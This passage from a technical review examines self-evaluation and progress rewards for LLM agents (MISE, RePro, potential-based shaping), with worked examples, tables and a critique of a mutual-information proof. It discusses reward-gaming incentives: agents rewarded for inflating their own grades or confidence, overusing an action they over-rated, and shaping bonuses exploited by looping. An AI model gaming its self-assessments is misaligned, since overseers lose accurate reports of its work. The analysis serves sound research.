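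Zhu also explains how rewarding only the outcome can make an agent's verdicts less accurate. When an agent gives a wrong answer and admits it, GRPO applies the negative advantage to the admission as well as the answer. When an agent wrongly doubts a correct answer, GRPO reinforces the doubt. With a 3-billion-parameter model that could revise its query over several turns, the share of "wrong" verdicts attached to correct answers rose from 18.7 to 36.5 percent under outcome-only training. With the bonus, it was 2.2 percent. The same problem could arise in any method where the agent acts and grades itself in one reply and a single reward covers both.

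However, the bonus did not make the agents good at spotting their own errors. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of "wrong" verdicts that were given to correct answers fell from 44.4 percent with outcome-only training to 7.7 percent with the bonus, and task accuracy rose from 75.1 to 76.5 percent. But the published rates together imply that the agent called only about 2 percent of its answers wrong, when 23.5 percent were. If most answers are correct, a verdict of "correct" usually earns the agent the bonus, so it has little incentive to check more carefully.

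*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to answer an open-ended question and then predict the scores that an outside judge, GPT-5.4, will give the answer. In the first phase, a single reward covers the whole response. It combines the judge's opinion of the answer with the accuracy of the prediction, so the model gains nothing from a high self-score unless the judge agrees. In the second phase, the program replaces the model's predicted scores with the judge's actual ones and trains the model to write those. It applies the loss only to the self-evaluation tokens, so this phase does not directly train the answer.

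Zhang and colleagues added the second phase partly because a model learns slowly from a calibration reward, which is a single number, whereas direct training supplies the right value for each score. r_C has the same limitation. A reward of −0.2 indicates that something was wrong with the model's marks, but not which mark to change or even whether the model marked too many actions good or too few.

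### What the calibration reward cannot detect

Since r_C compares two totals, it does not depend on which actions are marked good, only on how many. In the five-action example, there are ten ways to mark exactly two actions good, and all ten earn the full reward even though at most one of them is correct.

The tomato attempt shows a less obvious problem, which is that an inaccurate evaluator can get the same r_C as an accurate one, or a higher one. The attempt scored all four points, so its completion rate is 1. An accurate evaluator marks six of the seven actions good and the inventory check bad, which gives a share of 0.86 and an r_C of 0.83. An evaluator that also marks the inventory check good gets an r_C of 1. One that marks the inventory check good and the cookbook action bad still gets 0.83.

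Calibration penalizes accurate marks more when an agent succeeds with many wasted steps. Suppose it finishes the recipe in 20 steps, of which only eight were useful. Accurate marks would give a share of 0.4 and an r_C of −1. To earn the full reward, the model would have to mark at least 18 of the 20 steps good, and r_P would then be nearly the same for every step. This pulls the step-by-step grades back towards an outcome reward spread evenly over the attempt, which they were supposed to improve on.

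The underlying problem is that the share of useful actions and the share of points earned measure different things. They are somewhat correlated, because poor attempts tend to contain many wasted moves. But an agent can make nine sensible moves and then burn the only pepper, or wander for most of the game and still eat the meal.

The reward also distorts evaluations when the outcome is uncertain, because it encourages the evaluator to commit to the likelier outcome instead of expressing doubt. The evaluator in MISE reads the attempt but not the score, so it sometimes has to guess how the attempt went. Suppose a task ends in either complete success or complete failure, and the evaluator estimates a 60 percent chance of success. Its expected r_C is −0.52 if it marks 60 percent of the actions good, but 0.2 if it marks all of them good.

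A proper scoring rule is a formula designed to prevent this by making the expected reward highest when the stated probability matches the model's actual estimate. The best-known example is the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome. RLCR, a method that Zhang and colleagues adapted as their baseline, adds a Brier term to the reward for a correct answer. Adding a Brier term to MISE would remove the incentive to exaggerate, but MISE would still compare only totals.

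All of these checks need something outside the model to compare the grades with, which in MISE is the environment's score. Yao and colleagues call the method "label-free" because no one has to supply example solutions or mark individual steps, but every training game still has to return a score. On a task without a score, r_C is undefined and the grades are unchecked.

Even so, calibration improved the marks. LLaMA3-8B's agreement with Yao and colleagues' hand labels rose from 67.28 percent before training to 72.33 percent after MISE, whereas training on self-grades without r_C lowered it to 65.91 percent. Calibration probably helped because the model usually erred by marking too many actions good. It was also completing well under half of the cooking tasks, so r_C mostly pushed it to withdraw good marks. If the model withdraws the ones it has least reason for, accuracy improves even though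 r_C never identifies them.

### Results in three environments

Yao and colleagues tested MISE on the cooking game, ScienceWorld and WebShop with three models: LLaMA3-8B, Qwen2-7B and Gemma2-9B. They compared it with four other ways of training without solutions:

- Rejection fine-tuning has the untrained model play the games, discards attempts that scored zero, and trains the model to imitate the rest. On the cooking game this left 1,781 examples.
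- Online DPO plays each game twice and trains the model to prefer the better attempt. Only 42 of the 222 cooking games produced a pair with different scores.
- PPO uses the environment reward alone.
- Uncalibrated self-grading uses r_E and r_P but not r_C.

PPO and MISE trained directly on the competition's 222 validation games, so their published validation scores measure performance on games the agent had practised. Only the test scores show whether it learned anything general. The test is reasonable because the ingredients, their locations and the layout of the house change from game to game, according to Microsoft Research's *First TextWorld Problems* (2018). According to the documentation in TextWorld's *The Cooking Game*, test games also include new foods and new preparations of familiar ones.

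These are the results for LLaMA3-8B on the cooking game, in percent:

| Training | Replies in the required format | Success, validation games | Success, test games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.83 | 21.73 | 17.24 |
| PPO | 78.90 | 27.87 | 24.48 |
| Uncalibrated self-grades | 80.86 | 28.45 | 25.61 |
| MISE | 77.57 | 34.71 | 28.90 |

"Success" here probably means the share of available points, not the share of games won. Yao and colleagues average it in two ways and note that the two averages are equal when every task has the same maximum score, a condition that wouldn't matter if they were counting wins.

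MISE beat PPO by 4.4 points on the test games. The model's own grades account for only about one of those points, and adding r_C accounts for the rest. On the validation games, the self-grades added 0.6 points and r_C added 6.3. The published table doesn't include the spread across runs, so it is hard to be confident that uncalibrated self-grades helped at all. MISE followed the required command format slightly less often than PPO, so better-formed commands don't explain its improvement.

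The size of r_C's effect is a little surprising, because r_C rewards the grading and not the playing. Yao and colleagues explain it by arguing that better grading makes a better process reward. But because the model grades and plays with the same weights, it may also learn something about the game by learning to judge how well an attempt went, however the grades are used afterwards. A run with r_E and r_C but no r_P would help separate the two explanations, but their ablations do not include one.

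MISE also took about 20 hours longer than PPO, although both made three passes over the same games, so PPO might have closed some of the gap if it had run for as long. Rejection fine-tuning and online DPO each trained for less than 20 minutes on far less data, so their weaker results are little evidence of how well they could perform with comparable training time and data.

Yao and colleagues report that MISE generally outperformed the other methods by a wide margin across the three environments. On ScienceWorld, PPO made LLaMA3-8B perform worse than before training, which they note is consistent with earlier work.

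All the methods improved less on WebShop than on ScienceWorld. Gemma2 never made a successful purchase, before or after training, because it could not follow the required format, so the environment reward provided no training signal. For the other models, Yao and colleagues suspect that the gains were smaller because WebShop attempts are short. They average about 5 steps, compared with about 19 in the other two environments, which leaves less uncertainty about which step deserved the credit. If that is right, step-by-step grades should be most useful on long tasks, which are also the tasks where the sum of r_P most easily outweighs r_C.

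### Deliberately spoiling the grades

Yao and colleagues tested whether the content of the marks mattered by replacing them during training, using random marks in one run and flipped, deliberately false marks in another.

| LLaMA3-8B on the cooking game | Replies in the required format | Success, validation games | Success, test games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, no grades | 78.90 | 27.87 | 24.48 |
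| Random grades | 77.84 | 23.69 | 19.03 |
| Flipped grades | 2.81 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Random grades undid most of the benefit of training. The agent still did slightly better than the untrained model, because it also learned from the environment reward, but it would have done better with no grades. This rules out the idea that a reward helps simply by being dense.

The margin for error may be small. Random marks, which are right about half the time, lowered performance on the test games by 5.5 points. LLaMA3-8B's own marks were right about two-thirds of the time before training, and without calibration they raised performance by 1.1 points. If the effect changes smoothly with accuracy, the accuracy at which marks stop helping is not far below this model's starting accuracy, and a weaker evaluator might do more harm than good.

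The flipped run is more dramatic but harder to learn from. The agent stopped producing usable commands instead of becoming skilled at sabotaging the task. One likely reason is that an accurate evaluator marks a garbled command as bad, so flipping the marks rewards the agent for writing more of them. Its grading collapsed too. The figures are consistent with 19 readable marks for the 764 hand-labelled actions, 11 of them correct. The run shows that r_P needs a check, because it is strong enough to destroy a policy that is also receiving the environment reward.

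### After supervised training

Yao and colleagues also tried MISE on a model that already played fairly well. They first trained LLaMA3-8B on winning walkthroughs of the 4,440 training games, then compared MISE with two other ways of improving it further. ETO trains the agent to prefer the walkthrough to its own attempt, and StepAgent does the same for single actions.

| Method | Success, validation games | Success, test games |
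| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised training only | 66.54 | 58.53 |
| followed by ETO | 67.04 | 59.81 |
| followed by StepAgent | 67.21 | 59.69 |
| followed by MISE | 68.45 | 62.66 |

MISE added 4.1 points on the test games, about three more than either alternative. But before reinforcement learning began, this version's supervised training included GPT-4o's grades of the actions in the walkthroughs. The agent still marked its own attempts, but it had learned how from a larger model, so the result is not clean evidence for self-evaluation. Yao and colleagues also point out that MISE used new games, whereas ETO and StepAgent reused the training set.

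They give one example of how the grades might have helped. The walkthroughs try to open every door on the route, including doors that are already open, and the supervised agent copied the habit. It tried to open an open door 909 times in the test games, while the original model did so 15 times. After MISE the number fell to 665, so most of the habit remained. The game replies that the door is already open, which gives an evaluator reading the record direct evidence that the move was wasted.

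### The comparison with GPT-4o

On the cooking game, LLaMA3-8B trained with MISE scored 34.71 percent on the validation games and 28.90 percent on the test games, below GPT-4o's 43.66 and 51.08 percent. Yao and colleagues' claim that MISE brings models of about 7 billion parameters to GPT-4o's level on validation must therefore depend on results from other models or environments. The version that had supervised training before MISE did beat GPT-4o, but it was already ahead after the supervised training.

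GPT-4o is also an old model to compare against. OpenAI (2026) withdrew it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing it each day. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of text games whose results now include models from 2026. On ten cooking games from the same competition, GPT-4o scored 83.6 out of 100, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 both scored 100. On ScienceWorld, GPT-4o scored 61.4 and the two newer models scored about 95.

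These scores are not comparable with those in the MISE experiments. Cui and colleagues allow 100 steps per game, compared with 20 in MISE. Even a walkthrough of their cooking games takes 13.7 steps on average, so a 20-step limit leaves little room for exploration. The prompts also differ, because MISE's lists the available forms of command. When Cui and colleagues added such a list for Qwen3-8B, its cooking score rose from 18 to 32 percent.

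Small models have also improved. On the same ten games, Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Yao and colleagues' main model, scored 29.7, while the newer Qwen3.5-9B scored 73.3 without any of their training. A model as strong as Qwen3.5-9B would probably mark its actions more accurately, which should make its process reward more useful, but it would also make fewer wasted moves for training to correct.

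## What optimising the model's own grades amounts to

Training on r_P makes the model more likely to take actions that it will later mark "Good". Yao and colleagues argue that optimising these hindsight grades is equivalent to minimising the sum of a mutual information and a KL divergence, and they call this the first formal foundation for generative self-rewarding. The decomposition is sound, but a small example shows that it does not support the main conclusion they draw from it.

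### Two measures

Mutual information measures how much one uncertain quantity reveals about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The denominator is the probability that the pair would have if X and Y were independent. If they are independent, every ratio is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and so is the mutual information. If X is a fair coin and Y always copies it, the mutual information is log 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Conditional mutual information is the same quantity computed given something already known, which here is the attempt so far.

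The KL divergence has a similar form:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The average uses the probabilities of the first distribution, so swapping P and Q generally changes the result.

### A policy that has seen the future

Let h be the attempt up to the current decision, a the action, and f everything that happens afterwards. Yao and colleagues define a proxy policy that chooses a with f already in view:

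$$\pi_P(a \mid h, f) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)\,\exp\!\big(r_P(h,a,f)/\beta\big)}{Z(h,f)}$$

The formula takes the reference model's probability for each action and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the grade. Z is the sum of these products, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The constant β is the weight on the KL penalty. Suppose the reference model gives two actions equal probability, and the evaluator would mark the first good and the second bad. With β = 1, the proxy picks the first with probability 0.88. A smaller β raises that probability. At MISE's usual value of 0.1, and with r_P at half weight, the proxy is about 22,000 times as likely to pick the good action as the bad one.

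Physicists know this exponential form as the Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory in the 2000s to language-model training, where researchers largely rediscovered it.

The proxy is a mathematical device that is never used to play the game. It depends on grades that the evaluator never gives. For example, if the agent took the knife and then chopped the tomato, computing Z requires a grade for checking the inventory instead of taking the knife, followed by the same chopping, even though the agent could not have chopped the tomato without the knife.

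### Splitting the divergence

The actual policy π(a | h) sees only the past. To measure how far it is from the proxy, take the divergence between them for each future and average over futures. The derivation uses the proxy's average behaviour when the future is unknown:

$$\bar\pi_P(a \mid h) = \sum_f p(f \mid h)\,\pi_P(a \mid h, f)$$

Multiplying and dividing by this average inside the logarithm gives two terms:

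$$\log\frac{\pi_P(a \mid h,f)}{\pi(a \mid h)} = \log\frac{\pi_P(a \mid h,f)}{\bar\pi_P(a \mid h)} + \log\frac{\bar\pi_P(a \mid h)}{\pi(a \mid h)}$$

Now average both terms over futures and over the proxy's actions. In the first, multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by p(f | h) turns it into a joint probability divided by a product of separate ones, so its average is the mutual information between action and future. The second term doesn't contain f, and its average is an ordinary KL divergence. The result is

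$$\mathbb{E}_f\, D\big(\pi_P(\cdot \mid h,f)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid h)\big) = I(a; f \mid h) + D\big(\bar\pi_P(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid h)\big)$$

This is a standard identity. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026), a decision theory paper, uses it to write mutual information as the smallest possible average divergence between a single distribution and the members of a set of distributions.

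### A case with two futures

Suppose the agent is in a corridor and needs a tomato. Based on what it has seen so far, the tomato is equally likely to be in the room to the east or the one to the west. The rest of the attempt reveals which room it was in, so the proxy goes east with probability 0.9 if the tomato was in the east and 0.1 if it was in the west.

Averaged over the two futures, the proxy goes east half the time. The mutual information is therefore

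$$0.9\,\log\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\,\log\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

The other future gives the same figure. Here is the divergence for three possible policies, in nats:

| Policy's probability of going east | Tomato in the east | Tomato in the west | Average | Mutual information | KL term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0 |
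| 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.76 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

The best policy without foresight is 50/50, and no policy brings the average below 0.37.

As long as the evaluator and the odds of each future stay fixed, the mutual information is the same for every policy, so training can reduce only the KL term. In the corridor, once that term reaches zero, the agent still picks the right room only half the time, whereas the proxy picks it 90 percent of the time. This contradicts Yao and colleagues, who interpret the mutual-information term as the valuable one and write that minimising it lets the agent choose well in the present without searching the future, ideally as well as the proxy does.

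Yao and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to take the knife before it needs to chop. Suppose the choice in the corridor is whether to take a knife, which the recipe requires wherever the tomato is. The proxy now takes the knife with probability 0.9 in both futures. A 50/50 policy is again 0.37 nats away, but the mutual information is zero, so training can remove the whole gap. The agent learns this useful behaviour through the KL term, which Yao and colleagues describe as bringing in no effective information about the future.

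Researchers have examined the same split in on-policy self-distillation, where a model learns to match the next-token probabilities of a copy of itself that has extra information, such as a reference solution. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves that the best achievable policy is the average of the informed copy's distributions, and that the remaining loss is the mutual information. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result and reports its effect in training. When the teacher was given a reference solution, the divergence dropped briefly and then levelled off near its starting value, whereas it fell steadily with a separate teacher that had only the student's information.

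Yang and colleagues also show that the fixed term adds noise. It contributes nothing to the average gradient but affects the gradient from each example. In the corridor, going east earns "Good" in half the attempts and "Bad" in the other half. These grades cancel over many attempts, but may not in a single update, which uses only a few. They blame this noise for later problems in their training, where accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then fell, and the model began citing a reference solution it had not been given. MISE is probably less exposed to that last failure, because its hidden information is the rest of an attempt, which varies between attempts and is harder to memorise.

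The closest parallel to MISE is the method in *PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026), in which the teacher reads the student's own finished attempt. *PAST* proves that even a perfect teacher of this kind may teach the student nothing. In its example, the task is to write a string of bits that are all the same, and the student chooses each bit by flipping a fair coin. With ten bits, the student succeeds once in 512 attempts on average. The teacher looks up the last bit of the student's attempt and writes that bit in every position, so it always succeeds. The mutual information between the teacher's choice at each position and that last bit is log 2. But the student can't know the last bit in advance. Averaged over both possibilities, the teacher's choice at each position is 50/50, which is what the student already does, so the student learns nothing.

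Their experiments support this. On three mathematics competitions, showing the teacher the finished attempt raised the average score of Qwen3-1.7B from 42.8 to only 43.4 percent. When they also trained the teacher towards answers that a program had verified, the score rose to 48.4 percent.

Yao and colleagues' claim can be read more charitably as saying that the agent could learn to gather information earlier. If it looked through both doorways before choosing, the future would add little information about the tomato, and the mutual information at the moment of choice would be close to zero. However, the derivation takes the past as given at each step, so it does not cover this case. A low value also would not prove that the agent had become wiser. An agent that checked its inventory until time ran out would have a perfectly predictable future, so the mutual information would also be zero.

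### When the evaluator changes too

MISE's evaluator and policy share weights, so the proxy also changes during training. This can lower the mutual information without improving the agent. Suppose the evaluator drifts until it marks going east as good wherever the tomato was. The proxy then goes east with probability 0.9 in both futures, and a policy that does the same matches it exactly. The total divergence has fallen from 0.37 to zero, but the agent still picks the right room only half the time.

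Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should the Teacher Move?*, found a similar mismatch between divergence and performance in self-distillation. They trained Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions and copied the model's weights into its teacher at different intervals.

| Teacher updated | Average divergence | Test score after 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| every 2 steps | 0.031 | 22.5% |
| every 3 steps | 0.085 | 67.3% |
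| every 50 steps | 0.005 | 75.5% |
| never | 0.008 | 69.7% |

With the teacher updated at every step, answers grew past 8,000 tokens by step 10 and the run ended early. Updating it every 50 steps worked best over 100 steps, but in a longer run the score collapsed to zero after step 189. The best score in the longer runs, 80.6 percent, came from updating the teacher only when the student's reward had improved and its answer lengths were stable.

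Other experiments gave mixed results on how risky it is to update the teacher during training. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026), every schedule that updated the teacher beat a frozen one, even when the update came at every step. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports that training diverged when the student was its own teacher, but that a slowly moving average of the student's weights worked better than a frozen teacher. All these teachers supplied token probabilities instead of written grades, so the results show that a changing target can destabilise training, but not how often it would do so in MISE.

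### The divergence that training minimises

The proof has two further gaps. The first is that it uses the divergence between the two policies in both orders. The mutual-information split applies to D(π_P ‖ π), which averages over the proxy's actions. But the agent learns from its own actions, and Yao and colleagues' appendix proves the link to reward for D(π ‖ π_P), which averages over those. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the split does not hold for this reversed divergence.

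In the reversed version, the best policy without foresight is the geometric mean of the proxy's distributions, rescaled to add up to 1. In the corridor this is still 50/50, because the case is symmetrical, but the part that training cannot remove is 0.51 nats instead of 0.37. In other cases the two versions lead to different policies. If action 1 is better than action 2 in one future and equally good in the other, then at MISE's settings the proxy gives action 1 a probability of almost 1 in the first future and one half in the second. The ordinary average is 75 percent, and the rescaled geometric mean is about 99 percent. The geometric mean gives the sensible policy here, since action 1 is never worse.

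The second gap is that the appendix drops log Z from the objective on the grounds that it does not depend on the policy. That is correct in the standard setting described in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), where Z is a constant. But in MISE, Z depends on the future, which the agent's action helps determine.

Suppose an evaluator judges every action by the final result, marking it good if the meal was finished and bad if it was burnt. Action 1 always leads to a finished meal and action 2 always leads to a burnt one. With β = 1 and an even reference model, training on these grades gives action 1 a probability of 0.88. But for either future, the evaluator would give both actions the same grade, so dividing by Z cancels the grade and the proxy remains 50/50. Minimising the divergence from the proxy would therefore teach the agent nothing, because the entire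 training signal is in the term that Yao and colleagues drop.

This does not affect the method, because MISE trains on the grades and never computes the proxy. The equivalence can also be repaired by considering whole attempts instead of single actions, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof for agents. The target distribution assigns each complete attempt its probability under the reference model, multiplied by exp(total reward / β) and divided by a single constant. Maximising reward with a KL penalty is then exactly equivalent to minimising the divergence from the policy's distribution over attempts to this target, with no mutual-information term. The total of the hindsight grades can serve as the reward, since it depends only on the finished attempt.

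### What the policy learns from the grades

For a single decision, the result is simple. Hold the evaluator and the agent's later behaviour fixed, and count only the grade for the action itself. The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(a \mid h) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)\,\exp\!\big(\bar r_P(h,a)/\beta\big)$$

where the bar means the average grade over the futures that can follow the action. In the corridor, both directions average zero, so the policy remains 50/50. Taking the knife averages close to 1, so it becomes much more likely. Over several steps, an action also gains or loses from the grades of the steps it leads to. The agent therefore learns what the evaluator would tend to recommend in hindsight, insofar as the agent can predict it from the past.

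The mathematics holds whether or not the recommendation is right. An evaluator that always preferred the wrong room would produce the same 0.37 nats. *Know Thyself, Teach Thyself* (2026) makes the same point about self-distillation, where successful training guarantees that the student copies the teacher's distribution but not that the teacher's answer is correct.

Yao and colleagues argue for calibration because of this weakness. The KL term pulls the policy towards the proxy's average behaviour, which ordinary training does not check against the environment. Their argument supports checking the grades in some way, but not the particular formula for r_C, and it would hold without the mutual-information term.

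The cooking agent learned to overuse an action that had been graded too highly. LLaMA3-8B marked the inventory command good in 81 percent of cases, for an average grade of 0.62, although the command rarely helps. Training on uncalibrated grades raised the command's share of the agent's actions from 8.5 percent to 24.3 percent. With calibration, the share rose to 14.3 percent.

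## Rewarding progress instead of single actions

A long attempt can earn more reward than a short one under both MISE's marks and Self-Guide's labels. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns of this problem in rewards written by language models, where a bonus at every step can give the agent a reason to delay finishing. RePro and *RetroAgent* reward progress instead. RePro rewards a step according to the change in the model's estimate of how much of the task is complete. *RetroAgent* rewards a whole attempt for getting further than the agent had before on the same task.

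### How RePro turns estimates into reward

RePro's agent estimates its progress at every step, once while acting and once in hindsight, in both cases as of the moment just before the action. Ma and colleagues compute the progress reward for step t from the hindsight estimates, written p and scaled from 0 to 1:

$$r_p(t) = 0.1\,(p_{t+1} - p_t)$$

The last step has no later estimate, so it earns nothing from this term.

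One of their WebShop examples is a successful purchase in seven steps, two of which repeat earlier clicks. The table shows the reward for each step in the recorded attempt and in a hypothetical five-step version without the repeats.

| Action | Hindsight estimate | Reward, five steps | Reward, seven steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| search | 0% | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| open the product | 10% | 0.023 | 0.023 |
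| choose the colour | 33% | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| choose the size | 50% | 0.050 | 0 |
| choose the colour again | 50% | | 0 |
| choose the size again | 50% | | 0.050 |
| buy | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The totals are equal because every estimate between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(p_{t+1}-p_t) = p_T - p_1$$

Adding unnecessary actions to an attempt therefore earns no extra reward. With MISE's marks at half weight, two extra clicks marked "Good" would have added one point to the process reward.

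The same example shows how the reward can go to the wrong step. The estimate should have risen as soon as the agent chose the size, but it rose two steps late. As a result, choosing the size earned no reward, and the pointless second click on the size earned half of the total. Ma and colleagues present the example as a case of good tracking because the estimate stayed at 50 percent during the repeated clicks.

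Apart from the small reward for a readable reply, RePro's other terms mostly concern agreement between the two sets of estimates:

- Each step earns more the closer its two estimates are. These rewards add up to at most 0.2 per attempt, however long it is.
- The attempt earns 0.3 times the correlation between the two lists.
- The agent loses up to 0.2 if its first estimate while acting is above zero. After a success, it also loses up to 0.2 if its last one is below 100 percent.

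Agreement can therefore add up to 0.5 to the reward, five times the maximum for progress. Rewarding agreement trains the agent to predict its own later judgement, whether or not that judgement is right.

The penalty on the last estimate also encourages overconfidence, because it applies only to successes. Suppose an attempt has five steps, and the final hindsight estimate will be 100 percent after a success and 0 after a failure. Ignoring the correlation term, the agent gets a higher expected reward by announcing 100 percent than 0 whenever its chance of success is above one in seven.

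Ma and colleagues train with GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that compares the total reward of each attempt with that of other attempts at the same task. It also compares single actions taken in different attempts after an identical observation, using the reward from that step onwards. This second comparison reduces a reward by 5 percent for each step of delay, so padding an attempt with extra steps slightly lowers its reward. With this reduction, the progress reward counted from the first step is 0.090 in the five-step attempt and 0.086 in the seven-step one.

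The update applies to the tokens the agent wrote while acting. The hindsight estimates influence that update, but the model gets no direct reward for writing higher estimates.

### Potential-based shaping

The idea of rewarding differences comes from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier failures of simpler bonuses. A simulated cyclist rewarded for moving towards a goal rode in small circles, collecting the bonus on every lap. A soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball stood beside it and vibrated.

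Potential-based shaping prevents this by making the agent give back what it gained. The designer picks a function Φ of the state, called the potential, and adds this bonus when the agent moves from state s to state s′:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor γ, such as 0.95, sets how much a reward loses with each step of delay. The cyclist would gain potential on the half of the circle that approaches the goal and lose it on the other half. Over an attempt of N steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

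$$\gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent's actions can affect the potential of the final state but not that of the starting state, so the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an attempt can end. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this is necessary because each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, and no step follows the last one to subtract what it added.

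Under that rule, the bonus shifts the expected reward of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best. This holds for any potential, even a badly wrong one, though a wrong one can slow learning. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other added reward of this kind can make a worse policy look best.

### Why the guarantee does not cover RePro

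RePro's progress reward resembles potential-based shaping but breaks three of its conditions. The least important violation is the missing discount factor γ. This causes no problem in the comparison between whole attempts, which uses no discount. In the comparison between single actions, a detour that raises the estimate by 20 points and then lowers it again earns 0.001. The reward for success appears to be about 10, since Ma and colleagues count an attempt as successful if its final reward is at least 9.

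RePro also doesn't set the final estimate to zero. If two failed attempts start at 0 and end at 80 and 10 percent, they earn 0.08 and 0.01, whereas the strict rule would give them equal totals. RePro gives up the guarantee to keep this difference, which is all the progress reward can add to the comparison between whole attempts when all eight attempts at a task fail.

If the first estimate is always zero, the progress reward ranges from 0 to 0.1, while success is worth about 10. A policy that maximises the sum of the two therefore has a success rate at most one percentage point below the best possible. This limit holds however wrong the estimates are, but it does not account for the larger agreement terms.

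The third condition is that the potential must not depend on what happens next. Suppose the agent is on a product page and chooses between two colours, one of which is right. An ordinary potential gives the page a single value, say 0.4, and leaving it costs 0.4 whichever colour the agent picks. A hindsight evaluator might instead estimate the page at 0.6 if the purchase later succeeded and at 0 if it failed. With the final potential set to zero and no discount, the bonuses from the page onwards are:

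| | Right colour | Wrong colour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Potential based on the page alone | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Estimate made in hindsight | −0.6 | 0 |

The hindsight version reduces the right colour's lead by 0.6. If success were worth only 0.5, the wrong colour would score higher. RePro's weights are far too small to cause such a reversal, but its comparison between single actions is distorted in the same way, because a step that already looks promising in hindsight leaves less progress to reward.

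*Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that the guarantee also holds for potentials that depend on the states the agent has already visited. Forbes and colleagues allow potentials that depend on almost anything, but still require the added reward to be "future-agnostic", which a hindsight estimate is not.

The evaluator also changes during training, which is less of a problem. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical result assumes a fixed potential. But Devlin and Kudenko extended it in 2012 to potentials that change over time, provided that the value added on reaching a state is the same value subtracted on leaving it. RePro meets this condition because one reply supplies all the hindsight estimates for an attempt.

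### Results on shopping, household tasks and puzzles

RePro comes with no guarantee, so the evidence for it is experimental. Ma and colleagues tested it on WebShop, ALFWorld and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them. The WebShop and ALFWorld agents are Qwen2.5 models, and the Sokoban agent is Qwen3-4B. The table gives success rates in percent on 256 test tasks, averaged over ten successive checkpoints (saved versions of the model).

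| Task | Model size | GiGPO | GiGPO with progress estimates | The same with a format penalty | RePro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebShop | 1.5B | 59.8 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 76.1 |
| | 3B | 63.6 | 68.2 | 71.7 | 79.7 |
| | 7B | 71.8 | 74.7 | 75.6 | 80.5 |
| ALFWorld | 1.5B | 84.4 | 78.5 | 88.1 | 96.0 |
| | 7B | 90.1 | 91.4 | 97.8 | 97.5 |
| Sokoban | 4B | 76.1 | 74.1 | 79.2 | 81.6 |

RePro beat GiGPO in all six comparisons, by 5.5 to 16.3 points. In the table columns between the two methods, the agent writes progress estimates while acting but earns no reward for their content. Adding only a penalty for badly formatted output matched RePro on ALFWorld with the largest model and came within 2.4 points of it on Sokoban. Ma and colleagues suggest that Sokoban leaves less room for improvement because its own reward already reflects partial progress.

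They repeated the WebShop training with three random seeds for the two smaller models. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, RePro scored higher and more consistently than GiGPO with progress estimates, averaging 76.2 percent with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, compared with 65.8 percent and 8.7 points. The 7-billion-parameter results come from a single run.

These comparisons give the self-assigned reward too much credit, because RePro also includes the warm-up on examples annotated by DeepSeek-V4. The attempts in those examples came from models that had already trained with GiGPO, so a warmed-up agent starts with solutions that an earlier round of reinforcement learning had found. A fairer baseline gives the agent the same warm-up and then trains it with ordinary GiGPO. These are the WebShop success rates at the best checkpoint of each run:

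| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warm-up only | 0.00 | 28.52 | 61.72 |
| Warm-up, then GiGPO | 75.00 | 78.91 | 79.69 |
| RePro | 81.64 | 83.59 | 84.38 |
| RePro without the warm-up | no result | no result | 80.08 |

The self-assigned rewards added 6.6, 4.7 and 4.7 points, or 17, 12 and 12 of the 256 tasks. A single success rate in this range has a sampling error of about 2.5 points, so none of the three differences is convincing alone, but all three are positive. Ma and colleagues also chose each best checkpoint by its score on the same tasks they report results for, which inflates every figure and adds noise to the comparison.

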